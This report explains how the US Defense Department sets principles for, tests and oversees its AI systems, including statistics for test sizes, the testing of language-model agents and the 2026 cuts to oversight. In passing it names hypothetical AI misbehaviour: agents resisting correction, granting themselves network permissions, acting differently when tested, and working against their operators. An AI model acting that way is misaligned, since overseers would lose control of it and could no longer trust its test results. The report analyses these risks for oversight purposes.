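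In July 2021 the center announced a trial of a new review for the AI it bought, according to JAIC's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to Pilot a Responsible AI Procurement Process*. The review would check that purchases matched the five principles and make clear to companies what the department expected of them. The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that was developing a certificate for responsible uses of AI, helped with the trial. Contracts are a good place for principles because a company has to deliver what it agreed to. To apply the "traceable" principle, for example, a contract might require the company to hand over a description of the training data, and an official can easily check whether it has done so.

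Two months earlier, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks had reaffirmed the principles in a memo (Department of Defense, 2021) and set out six tenets for applying them. They covered governance, troops' trust in AI, how the department develops and buys AI, the formal requirements for new systems, cooperation with companies and allies, and staff training. Hicks also set up a working council with members from the services and the main Pentagon offices, including the operational test office, and told it to write a detailed plan.

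The tenet on requirements may have been the most important for engineers, because a Pentagon program manager builds what the requirements document specifies. If the document includes a certain range and speed but not a way for operators to stop the system, the money will go to range and speed. Hicks wanted responsible AI written into these documents, including those that go to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who approve what new equipment must be able to do.

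The tenet on trust called for a testing framework that would include live monitoring, feedback from users and "algorithm confidence metrics", which are a model's own estimates of how likely it is to be right. If software labels a vehicle as a tank with 55 percent confidence, a sensible operator will look again. The estimates give no such warning about an AI agent that has high confidence in its work but is pursuing the wrong goal. Live monitoring might catch the agent if someone has thought about what to monitor. Hicks's memo repeats the principle about deactivating systems, but none of the six tenets deals with a system that resists correction.

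### What the Defense Innovation Unit asked its vendors

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) had a more immediate need, because its project managers wanted something they could show vendors. In March 2020, DIU began testing ways to apply the principles to its own projects, which ranged from underwater autonomy to predicting when equipment would need repair. It published the resulting Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021. One trial, a good example of what the guidelines involve, was a predictive health project in which DIU wanted software to help military doctors detect cancer in medical images.

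The first phase, planning, takes place before the vendor builds anything. The vendor and the government have to define the task, decide how to measure success, and choose a baseline for comparison. For the cancer software, the baseline might be the accuracy of a pathologist working without it. Bryce Goodman, who helped write the guidelines, has said that defining the task matters most, because AI is worth using only if it offers an advantage. The planners also ask who owns the data, how it was obtained and whether it suits the task. Patients may have agreed to one use of their scans but not to another.

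The planners then list the people the system could harm and estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be. For the cancer software, a missed tumor would presumably rank as more serious than a false alarm, though a false alarm could still put a healthy patient through a biopsy. The planners name one person to answer for difficult choices, such as accepting a less accurate model because doctors can follow its reasoning. They also agree on how to return to the old method if the new one fails.

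The guidelines' questions for the development phase cover how the vendor will prevent deliberate or accidental manipulation of the data or outputs, who will monitor the system's performance once it is in use, which measurements they will use, and who can approve changes. Users also need a way to check the system's answers, and auditors need a way to examine how it works. For example, the cancer software could mark the suspicious cells on the image so that doctors can check its answer.

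After deployment, the people in charge have to repeat the same checks on a schedule. They have to confirm that the task and the incoming data still match the plan, test whether the system still does its job, and review the list of possible harms. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner, its images may look different from the ones the model was trained on, and the software could start missing tumors even though its code hasn't changed.

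These questions made the principles much easier to enforce. A manager can ask for a model's error rates among different groups of patients and send it back if the gaps are too wide, whereas nobody can inspect a model for "equity" in general. Meeting the "responsible" principle now meant providing a responsible person's name and phone number, and meeting the "governable" principle meant, in large part, having a plan for going back to the previous system.

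A plan to bring back the old system is enough for cancer software, because a doctor can close the program and return to the microscope. It would do less to contain an AI agent that had given itself new permissions on a military network, since restoring the old system wouldn't remove the agent from the new one. Few people were deploying agents of that kind in 2021, so DIU's trials provide little evidence of whether the guidelines would work on them.

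### Sixty-four tasks and a theory of trust

Hicks had asked for the final version of the departmental plan within 150 days, or by October 2021. The *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* came out in 2022. According to GAO, it divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", grouped them under Hicks's six tenets, and assigned them to particular offices. The CDAO was to lead, and the services and agencies had to find their own people and resources for their share.

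CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first tasks completed was appointing Responsible AI leads in the services and agencies. This was a sensible start, since the other tasks needed someone to do them. It also shows a weakness of long task lists, since an auditor can mark this task complete even though appointing a lead doesn't by itself make any AI system more reliable.

The pathway's main argument was that trust would speed up the adoption of AI. Troops who doubt a piece of software will leave it switched off and gain no advantage from it. If testing and training give them good reason to rely on it, they will start using it sooner, so assurance saves time overall even though each test takes some. *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, a set of slides by Johnson, the department's Chief of Responsible AI, summarized the idea as three demands: AI systems should do what they're supposed to do,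 they should not do what they're not supposed to do, and the troops should trust them. The slogan was "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First".

This was a clever way to persuade an organization that wanted speed to accept caution, and it is probably true of many systems. But people can also trust a machine too much. The Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 relied on the system because they were trained to, and more trust would have made things worse. Trust is useful only when the system is reliable. A department that judges its assurance work by how many people adopt the technology might not notice when it has persuaded them to rely on an unreliable system.

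The second of Johnson's demands is broad enough to cover an AI system that works against its operators. The slides also list three difficulties facing AI assurance: the speed of technical progress, a shortage of qualified staff, and the "Nascency of Alignment Tradecraft & Testing". The official in charge of Responsible AI thus recognized alignment as a problem for the department and thought methods of testing for it were still at an early stage. The department's online Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides project teams through questions about risk, could link only to existing tools, which partly explains why its checklists were much more detailed on data and performance than on alignment.

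The department's vocabulary was another obstacle. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that the principles needed more standard definitions before people could apply them. It suggested borrowing most of these from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, and adapting "governable" to the agency's term "safe". This would have made it easier to compare military and civilian tests, but the two words mean different things. An AI system that nobody can switch off may still be safe because it is too weak to do much damage, but it would become less safe as its abilities grew.

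### Responsible AI in 2026

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy that changed the emphasis of "Responsible AI", under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" (Department of War, 2026). The department would no longer use models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interfered with truthful answers, or models whose vendors' usage policies might limit lawful military work. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to develop benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models and make them a main criterion for purchases. New contracts for AI services would have to allow "any lawful use".

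The department's reasons are partly about reliability. An intelligence analyst needs accurate answers, and a model that slants them to suit someone's politics is a bad tool, whichever way it leans. A commander also doesn't want to discover in the middle of an operation that a model will refuse a lawful task because of a policy its maker wrote for the general public. The department has always taken unreliability to mean a failure to perform as required, and that includes such a refusal.

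Critics object that these two tests leave out most of what Responsible AI used to mean. A model could be free of ideology and come with no restrictions on its use, yet still confuse ambulances with tanks. The earlier approach called for testing a system for its intended use and continuing to test it for as long as it was in service. The section of the strategy that redefines Responsible AI doesn't call for either. Elsewhere, the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to speed.

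The demand for objectivity is also hard to turn into a requirement that officials can check. The strategy does not define the term, so contracting officers will have to wait for the benchmarks to learn what it means. The Defense Innovation Board had already warned in 2019 that "continual emphasis on complete objectivity is misleading", because every AI system contains some bias from its designers' choices about data and measurements. The Board wanted some kinds of bias, such as a targeting system that leans toward sparing civilians. Benchmarks could still be useful for catching models that give plainly false answers about politics or history.

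A further objection is about who decides when AI is too risky to use. A vendor's usage policy can bar a model from legal work that it does badly. Once contracts allow any lawful use, only the government makes that judgment. There is a decent argument for this, because voters can hold a government to account but not a software company. But it makes the government's own limits more important. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Slotkin, argues that Congress should set those limits, covering AI from development through testing and fielding to monitoring after deployment. It adds that some command decisions are too consequential to leave to machines. The department's approach has changed a good deal since 2018, when it commissioned ethical principles partly to win over companies that had doubts about military work.

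Hegseth also wrote in the strategy that moving too slowly is a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He may have meant imperfect agreement among offices and plans, since the sentence comes in a passage about speed and adoption rates. AI safety researchers would find it alarming, because they would read "alignment" as referring to the goals of AI systems. The strategy doesn't explain the term, which is unfortunate in a document that sets the department's attitude to risk.

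Hegseth did not repeal the five principles, but the strategy doesn't mention them. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of putting them into practice, and treated the new rules on models as a clarification. Project managers may find it harder to see the rules as a clarification, because Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. A manager can still cite the "governable" principle to justify spending a month testing an off switch, though a colleague who wants to skip the test can point to the newer strategy.

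President Trump's memorandum of June 5 should strengthen the first manager's case. The memorandum requires the military's advanced AI to be reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). "Controllable" is close to "governable" but arguably stronger, since operators may be able to switch a system off without being able to direct what it does. The list has no direct equivalent of "traceable", though accountability depends on traceability in practice. If an AI agent deleted military files, investigators would need good records to work out whether it had malfunctioned, followed a hacker's instructions or acted against its operators on its own.

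## How does the Pentagon test an AI system, and what does a pass prove?

The 2020 principles require the department to test every AI system within its defined uses. Suppose, for example, the Army wants an image classifier for a small surveillance drone. The software sorts the drone's pictures into those that show a military vehicle and those that don't, and a soldier looks at the ones it flags. This is among the easiest AI systems to test, because every picture has a right answer and running another thousand through the software costs almost nothing.

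*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) explains that the department's instructions and manuals set the requirements for testing, while its guidebooks add detail. Program managers must follow the manuals, but the guidebooks are mostly advice.

### Stating the requirement

The Army would probably buy the classifier through the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the pathway's two phases. During planning, the program office writes strategies for testing, buying, securing and supporting the software. During execution, developers release the software in short cycles, starting with the simplest version worth giving to users. The 2020 instruction that set up the pathway replaced the traditional fixed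 list of requirements with one that can change as users try the software. A changeable list suits software, but testers still need to know what the current version has to achieve before they can decide whether it passed.

Testers could work with a requirement that, for example, the classifier find 99 percent of military vehicles in daylight, from heights of 100 to 500 meters, over desert, forest and snow. The requirement would also have to limit false alarms, because a classifier that flagged every picture would meet the 99 percent target. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates the problem with an imaginary detector for chemical weapons. If the contract pays the company only for catching attacks, training will push the detector to raise the alarm at almost anything, making it unusable for troops.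 Testers therefore need to find out early what the developers are trying to maximize and what the contract pays them for.

The guidebook also advises checking whether enough suitable data exists before committing to a design. If the Army has few drone pictures of vehicles in snow, it can collect more, simulate some, or drop snow from the requirement. Narrowing the requirement is legitimate as long as the commanders who receive the classifier know about it.

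### Developmental testing

A government test team does this work with the contractor, following the guidebook. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must approve the testing strategy for the largest programs, though a drone classifier would be very unlikely to be that large.

The team starts with the data. In verification, it checks whether the labels are correct, whether there are enough varied pictures to train a model, and whether anyone has tampered with them. In validation, it checks whether the pictures match the mission. Desert pictures, for example, would not suit a unit going to Norway. The guidebook recommends that developers supply a "data card", which records where the data came from and what they did to it, and a "model card", which describes the model's purpose and known weaknesses.

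Next, the team measures how well the trained model performs on pictures it has not seen. Suppose the team tests it on 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show a vehicle. The classifier flags 110 pictures, and 90 of those show a vehicle. Its recall, the share of vehicle pictures that it found, is 90 percent. Its precision, the share of flagged pictures that show a vehicle, is about 82 percent. Its accuracy, the share of all pictures that it sorted correctly, is 97 percent. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored 90 percent.

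All three figures are averages, and the Department of Defense's guidebook warns that averages often describe machine learning badly. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft will behave strangely near the speed of sound, so they know to test it carefully there. No comparable theory predicts where a classifier will fail. It may recognize a truck from 200 meters and from 300, but miss it from 250 because of a shadow. Standard test designs sample a few points and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. The guidebook concludes that these designs tend to make machine learning systems look more predictable than they are and to miss their worst behavior.

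It therefore recommends measuring worst-case performance separately, with tests that search for failures. If a shadow across the hood makes the classifier less confident, testers can try a longer shadow next, then add mud. Software can automate much of this search if the testers have a simulation they trust. Mathematical methods can sometimes also put a limit on how wrong a model can be.

Engineers can also design around the weakness with runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks whether conditions resemble those in the model's training data and, if they don't, switches to a simpler, more dependable alternative. For the classifier, the alternative might be a soldier who looks at every picture taken in fog. This should make the drone team more robust, but testers must also check that the monitor notices fog, that the switch happens in time, and that the soldier is still paying attention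 after three hours of clear weather.

CDAO (2024) published four frameworks that divide testing in a similar way. One covers the model, another its integration into a larger system, a third the people who use it, and the last its performance in operations. The division is useful because a good model can still fail as part of a larger system. The classifier might work well on a laptop but miss vehicles aboard the drone, whose smaller computer can only run a compressed version. According to CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, the office also offers shared testing software through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability so that each program doesn't have to build its own.

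### Operational testing

The Army's operational test agency now takes over. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Defense Department's operational test office issued in December 2024, governs this stage. The manual's most useful rule calls for four sets of pictures. Developers train the model on one, tune it on another, and share a third with the testers so that both sides measure the finished model consistently. The testers also keep a fourth, independent set that the developers never see. This set must resemble real operations, include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and allow for erroneous inputs.

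Without the hidden set, a contractor could tune the classifier to the test, even unintentionally. But the hidden set may be hard to collect, because pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles may be rare. The manual allows simulated data, and the set is expected to grow over time. However, if simulated snow looks cleaner than real snow, a pass on the simulated pictures doesn't prove much about how the classifier will perform on real ones.

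The agency tests the whole system, including the soldiers who use it. It measures how often the system does its task correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds, and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. Even a classifier with good recall won't help if soldiers have learned to ignore its alerts. The manual also requires testers to attack the AI in ways such as poisoning its training data or disguising vehicles to fool it.

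### After fielding

The program manager has to plan how to monitor the classifier in service and decide in advance what will trigger new tests. The Department of Defense's manual requires test organizations to support this work by making it possible to detect "data drift" promptly. Data drift means that the incoming pictures no longer resemble the ones used in development, which could happen if an enemy repainted its trucks. Test organizations also have to support automatic alerts and a way to return to an earlier version if performance drops.

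The purchasing rules are less helpful here. Lugo and Davis invented an AI program and an ordinary software program, followed both through the planning steps of the Software Acquisition Pathway, and noted where the rules gave explicit, partial or no support. The pathway handled modular development and general cybersecurity well but gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing how a model was built, responding to drift, or deciding when to retrain. The department's supplementary AI documents fill some of these gaps, but a program office has to find and interpret them itself. Lugo and Davis recommend creating an AI-specific branch of the pathway.

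Because the study used invented programs, it can identify gaps in the rules but not how often those gaps affect real programs. A busy manager could follow the pathway and field the classifier without deciding how much worse it may get before somebody retrains it, though a careful one could still read the operational test manual and write a good monitoring plan.

### How many pictures are enough?

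Even if the program has enough testers, nobody waives the rules, and the classifier finds every vehicle in its final test, how much that proves depends on how many vehicles the test included.

A classifier that finds exactly 99 percent of vehicles has a 0.99 chance of getting one vehicle picture right. Its chance of getting two in a row right is 0.99 × 0.99, and its chance of getting 299 in a row right is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. A worse classifier would have an even smaller chance. So if the Army's classifier gets all 299 right, the testers can claim with 95 percent confidence that it finds at least 99 percent of vehicles.

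For any required reliability R and confidence C, the number of trials without a failure is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, and testers round the answer up. For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, n is 299. For R = 0.999 it is 2,995, so cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many trials. At 95 percent confidence, n is roughly three divided by the permitted failure rate.

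"Ninety-five percent confidence" means that a classifier below the standard has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that a classifier that passes has a 95 percent chance of being good enough. If contractors sent the Army only bad classifiers, a few would pass, and all of those would be bad.

Good classifiers also often fail the test. One that actually finds 99.5 percent of vehicles, better than the Army asked for, would miss at least one of the 299 about 78 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent, it would fail about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow one miss if they decide to do so beforehand, but they then need 473 pictures to support the same claim. If they instead let the contractor make a small change and try again after each failure, a classifier that finds just under 99 percent of vehicles has roughly a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten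 attempts, even with new pictures each time.

The formula depends on three assumptions. One is that the trials are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Suppose the 299 pictures come from 30 short videos, about ten frames from each. If the classifier tends to get a whole video right or wrong, the Army has run closer to 30 trials than 299. Thirty trials without an error support a claim of only about 90 percent reliability.

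The trials must also reflect real operating conditions, in realistic proportions. Suppose a fifth of the drone's missions take place over snow, where the classifier misses half the vehicles, but the test contains no snow. The classifier could get every test picture right and still miss at least a tenth of the vehicles it meets in service. An enemy makes this worse by choosing conditions in which the classifier fails, so testers have to search for worst cases as well as count successes.

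Finally, the system must behave in the test as it does in use. For the classifier, this mostly means running the same version on the same hardware. A more capable model might recognize a test and act differently, a possibility that Pistillo and Stix (2025) take seriously in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*.

Even when all three assumptions hold, the formula counts every failure as equal. Missing a parked truck counts the same as missing a column of tanks, although a commander would not consider them equally serious. The Department of Defense's guidebook notes that software doesn't wear out like an engine part, and that machine learning errors are unpredictable in timing and size. According to Pistillo and Stix, the guidebook also says a reliable system should "dependably not do undesirable things". Testers can fairly easily count how often a system finds vehicles, but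 they can't draw a random sample of undesirable things because nobody has a complete list of them.

### What changes for a language model

Suppose an Army headquarters wants a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarize intelligence reports, answer questions and draft orders. The operational test manual that suited the classifier doesn't apply, because the Department of Defense excluded generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The department promises to update the manual when testing procedures for these kinds of AI mature. The current version still includes an instruction for test planners to account for "hallucinations", even though that problem is best known from the language models it excludes.

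The developmental guidebook is little more help, describing the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaving a fuller treatment to later editions. But it does identify the main difficulty, which is that people often use these models for tasks their developers never trained them to do. Testers may therefore have to find out which other tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does the task they were asked to test.

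The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) tried to fill this gap with a toolkit for generative AI, according to its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). The toolkit takes a project leader through each stage of a system's life, from design to use. It borrows much of its content from the earlier Responsible AI Toolkit and adds 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI. It starts with a prescreening guide that helps people decide whether they need generative AI at all. For instance, a supply officer who wants to know how many tires are in a warehouse would do better with an ordinary database.

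It is worth asking early whether a language model suits the task, because later testing won't make it good at a job it is unsuited to, such as counting tires. But the toolkit is a technical resource for people running projects, and it does not replace testing by an independent agency with hidden test questions. The project leader who answers the toolkit's questions usually wants the project to succeed. Radha Plumb, who headed the office at the time, presented the toolkit as a way to deploy these capabilities rapidly, which fits the department's view that trust speeds up adoption.

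The Department of Defense's guidebook refers testers to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for sorting risks, which has a companion profile for generative AI. Testers who use the framework map the possible hazards, measure them, and manage them. For the headquarters model, mapping might identify the risk that a summary leaves out a minefield. Measuring would mean finding out how often the model omits something that important. Managing might mean requiring an officer to read the original report before anyone moves troops.

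Summaries are harder to score than image classifications. A picture either shows a vehicle or it doesn't, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether a summary is good enough. The testers first have to settle on a standard, perhaps that the summary contains every threat in the original and invents none. If they then test 299 summaries and all of them meet the standard, they can make the same claim as they did for the classifier.

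The claim covers only summaries of similar reports. Drafting orders would need its own 299 trials, and answering questions about the law of war would need another set. Testing ten tasks would take 2,990 trials, which is expensive but possible, but the headquarters staff will soon want to use the system for an eleventh. Even within one task, they may phrase requests in ways the testers never tried, and models can be sensitive to small changes in wording. The assumption about real operating conditions was manageable for the drone because the Army could list heights and kinds of terrain, but nobody can list everything a headquarters might type into a chatbot.

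The department could restrict the model to the tasks testers have covered. That would make a pass far more meaningful, but it would lose much of the appeal of a general-purpose model.

### What happens after an update

A test without failures is evidence only about the version tested. If a vendor updates the classifier every week and the Army wants the same confidence in each version, the Army needs 15,548 successful trials a year. Running that many is easy with stored pictures, and the operational test manual calls for as much automation as possible. But tests that need soldiers in a field with a real drone can't be run every week.

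If the testers use the same pictures every week and tell the developers which ones the classifier missed, the developers will fix those cases, and the next version may do better on the test without doing better in service. After a few months, the developers will know much of what is in the hidden test set. The testers can refuse to explain failures, which makes the classifier harder to improve, or keep collecting new pictures, which costs money. The manual requires the test set to grow, which favors collecting new pictures, the better option.

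Some updates need less testing than others. Changing a menu's color, for example, shouldn't affect how well the software finds tanks. But with machine learning, it is hard to tell from the size of a change how much the system's behavior will change. According to the manual, training a model twice on the same data can produce two different models. The *DT&E of Software Guidebook*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, gives separate advice for software that developers release continuously, but testers still need fresh evidence about a new model even if they run tests more often.

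### Testing agents that carry out long tasks

In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examined how much confidence such testing could justify. It reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that agents weaken.

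Several of these assumptions are that testers know what they are testing well enough to put limits on what the system might do, specify what information it will receive, and list the systems it will connect to. But an agent can choose its own sources and tools while it works, and may bring in other agents that did not exist during the test. Testers also assume that the system's behavior is repeatable, that old evidence stays valid, and that the system's objectives stay the same. The remaining two assumptions are that parts that work separately will work together, and that a person can supervise the result.

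An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any one step can still often fail at a long task. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to prepare an option for a commander and gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If errors are independent and none gets corrected, it completes the whole task correctly only about 60 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent for the whole task, it would need to get each step right about 99.98 percent of the time. In practice, an early mistake may cause later ones because each output becomes the next input, or the agent may notice the mistake and fix it. Testers therefore learn more from running complete tasks than from checking steps separately, though running 299 complete tasks takes far longer than testing 299 pictures.

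Memory makes it harder to keep the trials independent. If an agent misreads a report on Monday and saves its mistaken conclusion, the same mistake may spoil its work for the rest of the week. Testers can wipe its memory before every trial to make the trials more independent, but if the agent will keep its memory in service, they haven't tested it under the conditions it will meet there. They could instead run week-long trials, each with a fresh agent, but 299 of them would take one test team almost six years unless it ran many at once.

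Teams of AI agents make mistakes that no single agent makes. One agent might send a supply convoy over a bridge on Thursday morning while another schedules the bridge for repair at the same time. Each plan could be sensible on its own, and each agent could have passed its own test.

Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into claims about it, evidence from tests, and an argument that connects the two. They think agents mostly weaken the argument. Testers can still set clear requirements and collect plenty of data, and the program can complete every item in its test plan. But testers often lack a good reason to think that the agent they tested will behave like the one in the field.

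Testers can still often support a narrower claim, such as that an agent with access to four named databases, and no power to issue orders, prepares one kind of report correctly at a stated rate. They can measure how much its results vary from run to run. They can also use software to block forbidden actions regardless of the agent's output, much like the device Milo Medin described in 2019. Some of these methods are still immature, so even the narrower claims depend on further work.

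They also propose judging the path an agent took as well as its final answer. An agent might recommend the right target after reading the wrong report, and a test that scored only the recommendation would count this as a success. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives similar advice about teams of people and machines. Because tests cover so few of the possible situations, testers need to know whether the system made its decisions for valid reasons as well as whether the result was good. Agents may be easier to examine in this way than the classifier, since they leave records of the files they opened and the tools they used.

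The study covers only documented practices, so the department may have better methods that it hasn't published. It also doesn't cover how to gather evidence on human supervision, because that requires experiments with operators. This omission is important because the Pentagon relies heavily on human operators to catch what testing misses. The department covers the testing of autonomous systems separately, in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

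Since some evidence can only come from use, Richard and colleagues want the department to keep reviewing its decision to field an agent. It would start with a small deployment, watch for changes in the agent's behavior or goals, and expand only as the evidence came in. Each piece of evidence would expire under specified conditions, such as the introduction of a new model or data source, and someone would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A pass could therefore expire within months, and a particular official would then have to order new tests or withdraw the agent.

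## Who makes sure the assurance rules are followed?

A rule that officials must retest an AI agent after an update only works if someone checks that they did. Most of the Defense Department's rules on testing AI are its own policies, which its leaders can change or waive, but Congress has written some into law. This distinction became much more important in January 2026, when Hegseth's AI strategy created a board that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning those that no law imposes.

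### Law and policy

Congress created the operational test office by law in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The office's director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and must give Congress an unclassified version of any classified annual report.

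Congress added several requirements in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists among them a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI and a common framework for assessing AI models. The act also requires the department to give Congress a formal certification before it eliminates certain red teams, the groups that attack a system during tests as enemy hackers would.

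Another provision requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must include the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

Most of the detailed rules on testing have weaker protection:

| Requirement | Where it comes from | Who can set it aside |
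|---|---|---|
| An operational test office that reports to Congress | Law | Congress |
| A common framework for assessing AI models | Law | Congress |
| Notice to Congress of waivers of Directive 3000.09 | Law | Congress |
| Senior review of new autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need |
| Test data that developers never see | Operational test manual | Apparently the new board |
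| The five AI principles | A secretary's memo | The secretary |

The rule on hidden test data is probably one of the department's most valuable, yet it appears only in a manual. It is unclear whether the new board could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. The strategy gives the board power over non-statutory requirements in general, but the directive assigns that waiver to the deputy secretary.

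### What the January 2026 strategy changed

In the strategy, Hegseth told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly. The Department of War's list of "blockers" to eliminate includes obstacles in data sharing, network approvals, testing and certification, contracting, and hiring. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The under secretary, Emil Michael, already oversaw developmental testing and now also controls the board, which can waive tests.

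Suppose the team buying the Army's drone classifier has no hidden set of winter pictures to test it on and would need four months to collect one. The board could waive the requirement and let soldiers use the classifier now. That might be the right decision if the soldiers now search thousands of pictures by eye. But a careful board would attach a condition, such as having a soldier check every picture taken over snow until the classifier has been tested on winter pictures.

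Safeguards of this kind are called compensating controls. The strategy doesn't mention any, as Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, pointed out to WashingtonExec (2026). It also doesn't require the board to publish its waivers, so people outside the department can't count how many tests the board has waived.

Hegseth also wanted the department to be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". Tillipman called it "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing methods.

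Thirty days is enough for some serious testing. For a headquarters language model, 2,990 trials would be enough to cover ten tasks. Grading them at ten minutes each would take about 500 hours, or roughly a month's work for three officers. They could do this for one model at one headquarters, but it would be much harder to do for several vendors' models at dozens of headquarters and then test them all again after the next release.

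The department's network approvals take far longer than 30 days. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, reports that an authorization to operate, the permission to run software on a military network, routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army needs separate authorizations for its office networks and for equipment in the field. If the Air Force has already tested an AI system that monitors aircraft engines, the Navy's testers don't even have to read the results before adapting it for ships.

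Courtney objects that the Barrier Removal Board deals with delays one at a time, after they happen. A standing process that let one service accept another's tests would save more time, and nobody would have to skip a test. For cloud software, Congress instead set mandatory deadlines for the officials who authorize it, which makes them answer sooner but still requires their approval.

The strategy also requires the department's AI office to measure how quickly the seven leading projects deploy their systems and report the results each month to Michael and the deputy secretary. The office also ranks a longer list of AI efforts by "speed and impact", and future funding depends mainly on how much people use the systems and how much the systems help with missions.

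Measuring impact is sensible, since a fast but useless system wouldn't score well. But the strategy includes no measure of how often systems fail. A manager who delays a release to fix a serious fault will have worse speed figures that month, and may have nothing to report that shows why the delay was worthwhile.

### The operational test office after the cuts

The operational test office, the main testing overseer outside Michael's chain of command, had already lost most of its staff. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel and to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. According to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he did so because an internal review had found that non-essential work was slowing the delivery of weapons, and because the cuts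 would save more than $300 million a year.

Published figures for the office's earlier size differ, mostly because they measure different things. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it had 94 people, including 82 civilians. CBS News reported 118 civilians. Senator Warren's office, citing GAO, gives 126 authorized civilian positions, but some of those may have been vacant, which could explain much of the difference. The reduction in civilians was therefore between 63 and 76 percent.

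Those figures don't include contractors. Hegseth's order also removed most of the office's contract staff, between 100 and 200 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Many of the office's analysts had worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that also managed the department's raw test data.

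The office oversaw 173 programs in 2025, down from 265, but the number of programs per civilian position has risen from two or three to almost six, and some of those civilians do administrative work. Staff told auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that they had more programs than before, or programs in fields they didn't know well. They lost access to test data for about two months when the support contract stopped. They also thought troops had become more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

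These judgments come from people whose office had just lost most of its staff, so they may be too pessimistic, though few others are better placed to know. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*, 2025). The military services still run their own tests.

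A second opinion is most useful when a fault is known but nobody has fixed it, as with the Patriot missile system before 2003. An independent office that reports to Congress can make such a fault harder to ignore, but only if its staff have time to read the test results.

Some programs may never reach the test office. The department has a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and quick fielding. Senator Warren's office notes that only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route were on the test office's oversight list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they worried that the services could use the route to avoid operational testing.

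Someone also has to extend the office's AI testing manual to cover generative AI, and the people who know the subject best now have less time for it.

Congress responded in the 2026 defense act by requiring the department to request enough money each year for the office to do its job. In their August letter, the lawmakers said the department wasn't meeting that requirement and had provided no analysis to justify the cuts. They also complained that all the office's unclassified annual reports were gone from its website by the end of July.

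### Responsible AI with three people

GAO's October 2026 review examined the officials who oversee Responsible AI, the other group responsible for assurance. From September 2024 to October 2026, its auditors interviewed officials, read the department's plans and surveyed ten military organizations, including the Army and Cyber Command, about one AI use each. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

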